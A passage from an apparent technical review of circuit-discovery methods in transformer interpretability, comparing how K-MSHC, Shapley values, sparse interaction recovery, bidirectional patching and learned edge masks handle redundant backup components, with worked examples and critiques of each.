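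Cumulative removal tests only one group of each size, so the order matters. Suppose the eight-head model fails when its score drops below 1.56, half its original value, and a researcher orders the heads by how far the score falls when each is removed alone. Removing $h_3$, $h_7$, $h_4$ and $h_5$ lowers the score to 1.54, and the procedure stops. It never tests the pair $h_1$ and $h_2$, though removing only those two lowers the score to 1.12. Ranking by direct contribution, as Oskin does, finds duplicates that are both active, but a dormant backup still ranks low because it contributes little until another component fails.

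Oskin's results also suggest that one ordering can miss many alternatives. A separate search found small sets of components, with a median size of eight, that could produce the same token when every other component at that position was set to zero. Starting the search from a random set instead of the required graph usually led to another sufficient set, and in about a fifth of these cases the two sets shared no components. The network ran normally at all other positions, so each set is sufficient only at the position of the prediction.

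### Sets in which any K heads suffice

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, make interchangeability part of the definition. They look for a set of heads $H$ such that restoring any $K$ of them, with the rest of $H$ knocked out, recovers enough of the task. (Here $K$ is a number, not a context set.) Writing $A$ for the score, the condition is

$$A\big((M \setminus H) \cup H'\big) \;\ge\; A(B) + \varepsilon\,\big(A(M) - A(B)\big)$$

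for every $H' \subseteq H$ with exactly $K$ members. The baseline $B$ is a damaged version of the model, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of the lost performance that must return. The score is the accuracy of a simple classifier that tries to separate correct from incorrect examples using the model's final-layer representation, reduced to at most five dimensions. It therefore measures whether the information is present, not whether the model answers correctly.

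Chowdhary and colleagues ask for the smallest such set, but any set $H$ of $K$ or fewer heads trivially meets their condition as written. If $H$ has exactly $K$ heads, the only subset to test is $H$ itself, and restoring it restores the whole model. If $H$ has fewer than $K$, there is nothing to test. They list the model's poor performance without $H$ as a property, but it has to be an extra condition. Even with that condition, the definition tests for redundancy only when $H$ has more than $K$ heads.

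Such a set is not subset-minimal. If $H$ has 30 heads and $K$ is 10, you can remove any 20 and the remaining ten are enough. The definition describes a pool of interchangeable heads, which is useful for finding backups. With $K = 1$ and the extra condition, a set of two or more heads is jointly necessary, like $\{h_1, h_2\}$ in the eight-head example. The model fails if you remove all of them but works if you keep any one.

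Testing every $K$-member subset is out of the question, so the search algorithm, Search-K-MSHC, uses two stages. It first narrows down the layers:

1. Knock out all the heads in a window of $W$ adjacent layers and record the drop in the score. Slide the window along one layer at a time.
2. Give each layer the smallest drop among the windows that contain it, so a layer scores highly only if every window around it matters.
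3. Keep the heads in the highest-scoring layers as the candidates. The baseline $B$ is the model without them.

(The printed algorithm starts every layer's drop at 0 and then takes minimums, so no layer could get a positive value. The starting value should presumably be very large.)

The second stage prunes the candidates:

1. Set $k$ to half the number of candidates.
2. Draw $N$ random sets of $k$ candidates, add each to the baseline, and find the set with the lowest score.
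3. If that score is below the required level, discard every head in the set. Otherwise halve $k$, but not below $K$.
4. Stop when $k$ equals $K$ and the worst of the sampled sets passes.

This search takes little compute. From 160 candidates, $k$ reaches 10 after three halvings, and each round takes $N$ tests. But discarding a whole set for performing badly assumes that its heads are unhelpful. If a task needs two heads together, a random half of the candidates contains just one of them about half the time. That set performs badly, and the search may discard a vital head because its partner was missing. The search therefore favours heads that work independently.

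Chowdhary and colleagues give a bound on how much the sampling misses. They assume that a share $\delta$ of the candidates are low-impact heads, forming a set $Q$, and that a set of $K$ heads always fails if more than a share $\delta_T$ of it comes from $Q$. Such sets should be pruned. If $\delta_T < \delta$, the expected number of non-overlapping sets that $N$ samples fail to detect is at most

$$\frac{|Q|}{\delta_T K + 1}\,\exp\!\big(-2NK(\delta - \delta_T)^2\big).$$

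With 100 candidates, $N = K = 10$ and $\delta_T = 0.3$, the bound is almost zero if 80 of the heads are low-impact, and about 1.4 sets if only 40 are. So the guarantee is strong early on, when most candidates are useless, and weak near the end. It covers only useless heads that the search fails to discard, not useful ones that it discards by mistake.

They ran the search on Gemma-9B, a Google model with about 9 billion parameters. They used windows of five layers, took the top quarter of layers as candidates, and set $N = 10$, $K = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. They repeated the search 20 times for each of three yes-or-no tasks, using batches of 50 examples.

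| Task | Intact accuracy | Without the candidate layers' heads | Level to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking sums | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Grammar | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Word problems | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The last column is calculated from the formula and the median accuracies. Since guessing would give 0.5, a "sufficient" set of ten heads can leave the model much worse at a task. The heads for grammar were mostly in layers 0 to 6, those for word problems in layers 0 to 3 and 11 to 20, and those for sums throughout the network. The selected heads varied between runs, and Chowdhary and colleagues take this as a sign that several equivalent circuits may exist. The search could also cause some of this variation because it uses ten samples per round. If 10% of the ten-head subsets failed, a sample of ten would contain no failures about 35% of the time.

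### Testing every pair

Measuring interactions gives more detail than testing whether removing a group breaks the task. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Computing the interaction of every pair takes 10,441 scores, including those for the 144 single removals and the intact model. This finds every redundant pair, wherever the two heads are in the model.

With this many pairs, a test at the 5% level would flag about 515 of them even if none interacted. Each interaction also combines four scores, each with its own sampling error. Computing all four on the same prompts and with the same replacement values cancels much of that error. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves that this reduces the variance when scores that differ by one component are correlated strongly enough.

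Testing pairs can also miss a dependence among three components, as with the three heads scored by accuracy. Aghilar and colleagues prove a related result for a label that depends on whether the number of 1s among three binary inputs is odd. Some standard interaction scores give every pair 0, which hides the dependence. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs, giving each a value of plus or minus 1/4, so the pairs appear to interact.

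A pair's interaction also depends on which other components are present. Two heads might back each other up in the intact model but work in series once a third head is gone. Testing pairs only in the intact model measures their interaction in just one context. Aghilar and colleagues instead record the strongest redundancy and the strongest cooperation that each pair shows in any context.

### Shapley values

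Shapley values, which come from game theory, average over contexts instead of choosing one. Start with every component ablated and switch the components on one by one in a random order. A component's Shapley value is the average change in the score when its turn comes, over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[F\big(P_\pi(i)\cup\{i\}\big) - F\big(P_\pi(i)\big)\Big],$$

where $P_\pi(i)$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in order $\pi$.

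In the eight-head example, whichever of $h_1$ and $h_2$ comes first adds 2 points and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1. Shapley values therefore detect both heads, which the single-removal test scored at 0. The other heads get the amounts in the formula: 1 for $h_3$, 0.04 for each small head, 0.5 for $h_7$ and −0.5 for $h_8$. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the intact and fully ablated scores, which is 3.12 here.

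Computing exact values requires scoring every subset, which takes 256 tests for eight heads but far too many for 144. Researchers can instead sample orders, each of which takes $n$ tests, so a thousand orders for 144 heads take 144,000 tests. The contribution of $h_1$ in each order is either 0 or 2, with a standard deviation of 1, so a hundred orders estimate its value with a standard error of 0.1.

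A Shapley value does not show whether another component could make the same contribution. In the example, $h_1$ and $h_3$ both have a value of 1, but removing only $h_1$ leaves the score unchanged, while removing only $h_3$ lowers it by 1 point. Two heads that add 2 points only when both are on would also have a value of 1 each. Aghilar and colleagues distinguish these cases with three numbers, calculated from each component's performance gain in different contexts. Uniqueness is the smallest gain in any context, redundancy is the gain when the component is added alone minus the smallest gain, and synergy is the largest gain minus the gain alone. The table applies these definitions to the score.

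| Head | Shapley value | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_3$, which nothing replaces | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_1$, which $h_2$ can replace | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One of two heads that work only together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Aghilar and colleagues applied the method to ten heads from the indirect-object task, few enough to test all 1,024 subsets. They report that it separated redundant backups from pairs that work together. Name mover 9.6 had negative uniqueness, meaning it hurts performance in at least one context. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that removing the head could raise the score. For larger groups, the method has to sample contexts. The smallest gain in a sample can't be lower than the true minimum, so sampling makes components look harder to replace than they are.

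Averaging also dilutes contributions that many components share. If $m$ heads can each supply the same 2 points, each gets a Shapley value of $2/m$. With 41 such heads, the value falls just below 0.05, and a threshold at that level would discard them all. Cancelling heads such as $h_7$ and $h_8$ are still a problem too, because each has a large Shapley value. Keeping every head with an absolute value above 0.05 gives $\{h_1, h_2, h_3, h_7, h_8\}$, which includes both backups and the cancelling pair. This set describes what the model uses reasonably well, but it is far from a smallest circuit.

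### Recovering a few large interactions

Interactions of every size can be recovered from far fewer tests if almost all of them are negligible. One way to express this assumption is to write the score as a sum of terms, one for each group $T$ of components:

$$F(M \setminus S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, c_T.$$

Each term's sign depends on whether $S$ removes an odd or even number of the group's members. This is a Fourier transform for functions of on-off switches. For the eight-head score, only ten of the 256 possible coefficients are nonzero: a constant, one for each head, and one of −0.5 for the pair $\{h_1, h_2\}$. The coefficients are enough to predict the effect of every possible ablation and to calculate the Shapley values.

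*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few coefficients are large (sparsity) and that these belong to small groups (low degree). It chooses which components to mask so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred bins. If a bin contains a single large coefficient, shifting the masks in a planned way flips its sign in a pattern that identifies the group's members, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message. For 100 components and groups of up to five, this takes about 20,000 runs, whereas there are about 75 million groups of exactly five. The experiments test words, sentences and other parts of the input, not components of the model.

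Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming hierarchy, meaning that when a large group has a big coefficient, most of the smaller groups inside it do too. They mask random subsets, fit a set of decision trees to the resulting scores and extract the coefficients from the trees. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one member from an important group were also important. About 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full fit.

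They also applied the method to attention heads in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions on American history. They studied three layers (96 heads) at a time. For each of 5,000 random subsets of these heads, they set the outputs of the other heads in those layers to zero, scaled up the remaining outputs, and measured accuracy on 120 questions. Collecting the scores took about two and a half hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. They then used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep, leaving the rest of the model intact.

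The chosen heads gave higher accuracy on 111 new questions than both the heads chosen by a model without interactions and the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. This held at each of three levels of pruning, in early, middle and late layers. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. These results are evidence that interactions matter for choosing a small circuit. They don't show that the circuits are minimal, because Butler and colleagues set the number of heads in advance and did not test whether each remaining head, or group of heads, was necessary.

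This takes about as much computation as testing every pair, since 96 heads form 4,560 pairs. A pairwise test removes only two heads at a time, while a random subset removes about half of the heads, so the fitted interactions describe a heavily damaged model. Studying three layers at a time also misses interactions between distant layers, such as those between the duplicate token heads in layer 0 and the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small.

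Hierarchy fails for a score that depends only on whether an odd number of components are on, because only the largest group then has a nonzero coefficient. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that the trees do poorly on such functions. Redundancy among many components satisfies hierarchy but violates sparsity. If any one of ten heads can supply the same 2 points, all 1,023 groups of them have coefficients of the same size, about 0.002. Such redundancy is also hard to detect by sampling, because a random subset leaves out all ten heads only once in 1,024 draws on average. Out of 5,000 draws, the contribution would disappear in about five. For the three name movers and eight backups of GPT-2 small, the expected number is between two and three.

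Sparse recovery is thus best at finding small groups, which a researcher can then check directly. Under a monotone faithfulness test, showing that $g$ proposed components are jointly necessary takes $g + 1$ ablations, which would be 12 for the eleven name movers and backups. The model must fail without all $g$ and pass when any one of them is put back. If the faithfulness test is not monotone, removing a smaller part of the group could break the behaviour even if the group meets these conditions, and ruling that out takes up to 2,048 tests.

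## Patching in both directions and learning a mask

Testing a group of components takes little compute, but someone has to propose the group first. Two kinds of method avoid forming groups. One restores single components in a damaged run as well as removing them from an intact one. The other uses gradient descent to learn a mask over all components at once.

### Removing and restoring

Most of the tests described so far use noising, in which the researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and replaces a component's output with an uninformative value. In denoising, the researcher instead runs the model on a corrupted prompt, to which the original answer no longer applies, and restores one component's output to its value on the normal prompt. If the original answer returns, even partly, that component can supply something the behaviour needs.

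Heimersheim and Nanda noted that the two tests detect different things. Chen and colleagues build on this by describing three ways a component $B$ can depend on the components that send input to it. In an AND gate, $B$ works only if all its inputs are intact. In an OR gate, one intact input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share.

| $A_1$ | $A_2$ | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
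| Normal | Normal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Corrupted | Normal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal | Corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts from the top row and corrupts one input. This doesn't change the OR gate's output, so both inputs look unnecessary. Denoising starts from the bottom row and restores one input, which changes the OR gate's output from 0 to 1, so both inputs look important. The AND gate behaves the opposite way, since corrupting either input changes its output but restoring only one does not. Both tests detect the inputs of an ADDER gate. Single restorations can therefore reveal backups that single removals miss, with only one extra test per component.

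Chen and colleagues checked this in a one-layer transformer with two heads, each with a fixed output of 1. For the OR gate, the next unit computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $x$ is the sum of the two heads. They compared three search methods: ACDC, edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each edge's effect from a gradient, and Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over the edges. With noising, all three found both inputs of the AND and ADDER gates. For the OR gate, ACDC and Edge Pruning found one input, and EAP found neither. EAP failed because $x$ is 2 when both heads are on, where the output is flat and the gradient is 0. With denoising, EAP found both inputs, because the gradient is 1 when both heads are off.

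### Sorting edges into gates

Chen and colleagues classify the edges of a real model by running a search twice, once with noising and once with denoising, and comparing the two circuits.

| Edge appears in | Classification |
|---|---|
| The noising circuit only | AND |
| The denoising circuit only | OR |
| Both circuits | ADDER |

This rule works for methods that score each edge while holding the others fixed, but less well for ACDC and Edge Pruning, which keep one input of an OR gate even with noising. That input appears in both circuits, so the rule labels it ADDER and labels its partner OR. Similarly, it labels one input of an AND gate ADDER and the other AND.

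The gates also determine which edges a small circuit needs. According to Chen and colleagues, the smallest edge set with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. The smallest set with the best possible completeness contains every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate.

Chen and colleagues define "completeness" differently from Wang and colleagues. They knock the circuit out of the model and measure how much the output changes, so a circuit counts as complete if the behaviour fails without it. Including one input of an AND gate is enough to meet this criterion, even though the behaviour needs both. A complete circuit in this sense is closer to a blocking set than to a list of everything the model uses. Chen and colleagues prefer their measure because the original depends on which sets $K$ a researcher samples.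 Over five runs, the standard deviation was 0.2 to 1.9 for the original measure and 0.03 to 0.13 for the new one.

### Results in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested the approach on GPT-2 small with the indirect-object task, the greater-than task and a task that requires matching a pronoun to its subject ("Many girls insulted themselves"). They first classified edges on the indirect-object task. They then ablated one or two edges into the same receiver and repeated this ablation 30 times for each receiver. The table shows how much the receiver still affected the output, measured as KL divergence.

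| Edges left intact | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| First only | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Second only | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results closely match the truth table, but the selection partly guarantees this because an edge counts as OR only if the noising search discards it. Joint removal is more informative. Removing either OR edge alone worsens performance by about 0.01, while removing both worsens it by 0.28, so these pairs are redundant in a trained model and a single-removal test would miss them.

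They then searched for circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges with noising, with denoising, and with both. When using both, ACDC adds the damage from patching an edge in each direction and deletes the edge if the sum is below $\tau$. To compare completeness, they removed each circuit from the model. The table gives the model's accuracy on the indirect-object task after removing 1,000 edges. Lower accuracy means a more complete circuit.

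| Search method | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| EAP | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| Edge Pruning | 32% | 27% | 26% |

Most of the improvement comes from denoising. Across all sizes, using both directions lowered the accuracy by at most 5 percentage points more than denoising alone. But circuits found by denoising alone were less faithful, which is the reason to keep noising. Circuits found with both directions were about as faithful as those found with noising alone, and clearly more faithful for EAP, as expected if EAP with noising misses every OR edge. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, without a significant gain in faithfulness, the contribution is largely theoretical.

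The completeness result is also not very surprising, because a denoising search optimises almost exactly what the evaluation measures. The search restores everything outside the circuit, leaves the circuit corrupted and requires the output to stay corrupted. For a single gate, this is the same as knocking the circuit out of a normal run. Severe damage after removing a whole circuit is also weak evidence that a method has found the right edges. In *Query Circuits* (2025), which explains a model's answers to individual prompts, the rest of the model scored close to random after the circuit was removed, whichever search method was used, although the circuits themselves differed in faithfulness.

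Using both directions made the results more stable. Chen and colleagues produced 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. For 1,000-edge indirect-object circuits, using both directions reduced the average difference by about 22 edges with ACDC, 5 with EAP and 90 with Edge Pruning. They report only these reductions, so it is unclear how much the circuits still differed. The extra search at most doubles the running time.

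They also looked at which components the gates connect. In the ACDC circuits for the indirect-object task, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates combined different classes. For example, an induction head needed both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. The three name movers fed the output through an ADDER gate. This pattern is plausible, but they found it by reading the graphs and did not compare it against randomly assigned edges.

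The proportions of the gates reflect the search method more than the model. Among 1,000 edges for the indirect-object task, ACDC found between 259 and 429 of each type, while Edge Pruning found 605 ADDER edges and roughly 200 of each of the others. The noising and denoising searches also have to return circuits of similar size. If the denoising circuit is too small, it omits some ADDER edges, which the rule then labels AND, and if it is too large, extra ADDER edges are labelled OR. Chen and colleagues found that a size ratio between 1.03 and 1.12 minimised these errors, so they treat equal sizes as the best setting. But the difference between the number of AND edges and OR edges equals the difference in size between the two circuits. Making the sizes equal therefore makes the two counts equal, whatever the model contains.

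In another small experiment, which they present as a toy task, they removed circuits associated with harmful answers. Accuracy on a dataset of such answers fell from 92.7% to 13.2% with their method, 29.2% with EAP and 31.4% with Edge Pruning. The comparison doesn't include the effect on unrelated abilities, which matters to anyone who wants to disable only one behaviour.

### Where the gates stop fitting

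The analysis assumes that the receiver feeds the output directly. Chen and colleagues state this assumption in the earlier version, but their illustration is not limited to that case. In it, $A_1$ and $A_2$ feed $B_1$ through an AND gate, $A_3$ and $A_4$ feed $B_2$ through an OR gate, and an ADDER gate combines $B_1$ and $B_2$ into the output. By their rule, the smallest complete set has five of the six edges. But cutting only the two edges from $B_1$ and $B_2$ to the output also reduces the output to 0, so two edges are enough.

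Both tests can also miss backups when gates are stacked. Suppose the output is $(A_1 \text{ OR } A_2) \text{ AND } A_3$. Removing $A_1$ alone has no effect because $A_2$ is intact, and restoring $A_1$ alone has no effect because $A_3$ is still corrupted. A greedy denoising search finds the backups only if it tries $A_3$ first. Restoring $A_3$ has no effect, so the search keeps it restored, and restoring either $A_1$ or $A_2$ then recovers the output. If the search tries $A_1$ and $A_2$ first, it returns only $A_3$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a greedy search may miss OR gates beneath an AND gate for this reason.

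Some dependences are not AND, OR or ADDER, even in a single layer. For example, when a behaviour needs any two of three inputs, neither test detects any of them. Chen and colleagues mention exclusive or as another exception. Removing or restoring one of its two inputs changes the output, so the sorting rule classifies the inputs as ADDER, even though removing both leaves the output unchanged at 0. In the eight-head example, the rule also classifies the cancelling heads $h_7$ and $h_8$ as ADDER.

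Real components also respond gradually, so their gate label can depend on the threshold. For the neuron described earlier, whose response levels off, removing one of its two inputs lowers the activation by about 0.02, while restoring one when both are off raises it by 0.96. The pair is classified as an OR gate at a threshold of 0.05 and as an ADDER gate at 0.01. The two effects are more informative than the label because they show how much of each input's contribution the other can replace.

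### Learning a mask over all edges

Instead of deciding on edges one by one, a researcher can give every edge a dial between 0 and 1 and tune all the dials together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, introduced the version of this idea that later work most often builds on or compares against. They freeze the model and attach a mask value $z_{ji}$ to the edge from component $j$ to component $i$. The input to $i$ is then

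$$\sum_j \big[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big],$$

where $y_j$ is the output of $j$ in the current run and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on a corrupted prompt. A value of 1 keeps the edge, 0 removes it, and anything in between blends the two signals. The blend makes the loss differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust millions of masks at once.

During training, each mask is random. The method draws a value between 0 and 1, stretches the range slightly at both ends and clips it, so that many draws are exactly 0 or exactly 1. Training adjusts the distribution for each edge to minimise

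$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) + \lambda_1(t - s) + \lambda_2(t - s)^2,$$

where $s$ is the share of edges removed and $t$ is a target that rises during training. The method also trains the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, in the opposite direction, so the pressure grows while the circuit misses its target. Bhaskar and colleagues often set $t$ above 1, which no circuit can reach, to keep pushing towards smaller circuits. They added a second mask for each component, which can switch off all its outgoing edges together, because training had trouble reaching small circuits without it. At the end, they round every mask to 0 or 1, choosing the cut-off that gives the desired number of edges.

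They compared the methods on the indirect-object task with 30 templates, using separate prompts for training and testing. Each method had 200 training prompts and removed about 96.6% of the edges in GPT-2 small.

| Method | KL divergence from the model | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

With 100,000 prompts, Edge Pruning took 51 minutes and reached 0.20. In another comparison on this task, its circuit was as faithful as ACDC's but had less than half as many edges. On a simpler version of the task with one template, the methods were closer, perhaps because fewer edges interact there.

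The method also works on much larger models. CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, has about 3.9 million edges. For the task of judging whether a logical expression is true or false, Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit of 1,041 edges with an accuracy of 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. Although these accuracies are similar, the circuit gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of the prompts. With worked examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 edges agreed with the model 91.25% of the time. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 Nvidia H100 processors.

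### Why one backup usually survives

A mask rarely deletes both members of a redundant pair, because each one's value rises as the other disappears. To see how this works, suppose that training keeps heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the eight-head example with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. Losing both costs 2 points, and the penalty for keeping a head is 0.1. The expected loss is

$$2(1-p_1)(1-p_2) + 0.1(p_1 + p_2).$$

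This is 2 when both heads are deleted, 0.2 when both are kept and 0.1 when one is kept. At the start, both probabilities are 1 and the penalty pushes both down. Once $p_2$ falls below 0.95, the risk of losing both heads outweighs the penalty on $h_1$, so training pushes $p_1$ back up. As $p_1$ approaches 1, keeping $h_2$ no longer helps and $p_2$ falls to 0. Small random differences early in training determine which head survives. A single-removal test measures only the starting point, where each head looks dispensable on its own.

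The surviving circuit is faithful but omits the backup, as expected when the loss rewards only faithfulness and small size. Bhaskar and colleagues found signs of this when they removed edges from both the model and its circuits. Every edge that affected the model also affected the circuit, but some edges had a small effect on the circuit and none on the model. They suggest missed backups as one explanation.

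As further evidence, training with 12 random seeds produced circuits for each task that had nearly the same size and faithfulness, but not the same edges. The number of edges two circuits shared, divided by the number that were in at least one of them, was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, two circuits of equal size share three quarters of their edges. Some of the remaining edges may be interchangeable and others may hardly matter, but the overlap alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

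Adding a denoising objective helps to retain backups, but requires choosing how to combine it with the noising objective. Chen and colleagues found that training one mask on both made the two objectives' gradients interfere, so they trained two masks separately and averaged them. If the noising mask gives an OR edge 0 and the denoising mask gives it 1, the average is 0.5, and the rounding cut-off determines whether the edge is kept.

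### Later versions

Rounding is a problem for any mask whose values can settle between 0 and 1. In the toy transformer's OR unit, two heads with mask values of 0.5 add up to 1 and give the full output. Rounding could keep both heads or delete both, even though the trained mask was perfectly faithful.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) reduce this problem by gradually pushing each mask toward 0 or 1. Each mask is $\sigma(\beta s)$, where $s$ is a trained number, $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ grows during training until the step is nearly vertical. They add a penalty proportional to the sum of the masks. They applied the method to individual neuron outputs in a 58-million-parameter model trained to edit strings, for example by copying or reversing them. The circuits kept between 13% and 39% of the neuron outputs and scored 0.90 to 0.99 for faithfulness,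 where 1 is a perfect match. In four compiled transformers, the method recovered every neuron of the known circuits. They state that the method does not guarantee completeness, and that mean and zero ablation selected notably different neurons.

*SafeSeek* (2026), which looks for circuits behind safety-related behaviour, avoids the mismatch by using rounded masks whenever it runs the model during training. Gradients still flow through the unrounded values, so training can continue. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches directly over subsets of heads and MLPs in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. It accepts a subset only if

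$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(S)}{\mathrm{KL}_\varnothing} \ge 0.8,$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(S)$ is the divergence with only the subset $S$ intact and $\mathrm{KL}_\varnothing$ is the divergence with everything ablated. The subset that passes is the one a researcher would report, so there is nothing to round.

Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, try to speed up Edge Pruning by first using gradient estimates to select a promising part of the model, then pruning only that part. They report that this takes 46% less time with no loss of faithfulness, and their method keeps S-inhibition heads that gradient estimates alone discard in very small circuits. This doesn't show that it keeps exact backups, because the effects of the S-inhibition heads roughly add up. A gradient filter that uses only noising could discard both inputs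 of an OR gate before the mask is trained. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) still uses the original Edge Pruning for comparison, training it on 13,000 indirect-object prompts with three seeds and a range of target sizes.

### Why a learned mask may not be minimal

Learning a mask can succeed where greedy pruning, which removes one component at a time, fails. In the eight-head example, turning $h_7$ and $h_8$ down together leaves the score unchanged throughout, so the penalty can push both to 0. Random masks make it harder to remove both, since any draw that keeps one head and drops the other changes the score by 0.5.

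But training does not establish that each remaining component is necessary. Gradient descent can settle on a local optimum. If the researcher fixes the number of edges and the behaviour needs fewer, the circuit will include unnecessary ones. The penalty also acts as a threshold. In the version of the example with thirty small heads, training with a penalty of 0.05 per head would remove them all, because that lowers the score by 1.2 points but reduces the total penalty by 1.5.

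A removal check after rounding the mask can make the circuit locally minimal. For the 1,041-edge circuit in CodeLlama-13B, this would take repeated greedy passes of at most 1,041 tests each. A pass over all 3.9 million edges of the model would take far more computation, so learning a mask first makes the check feasible. The check can only delete edges, though, so it can't restore any backup that training has already discarded. The researcher has to look for backups separately, for example by restoring discarded edges in a corrupted run.
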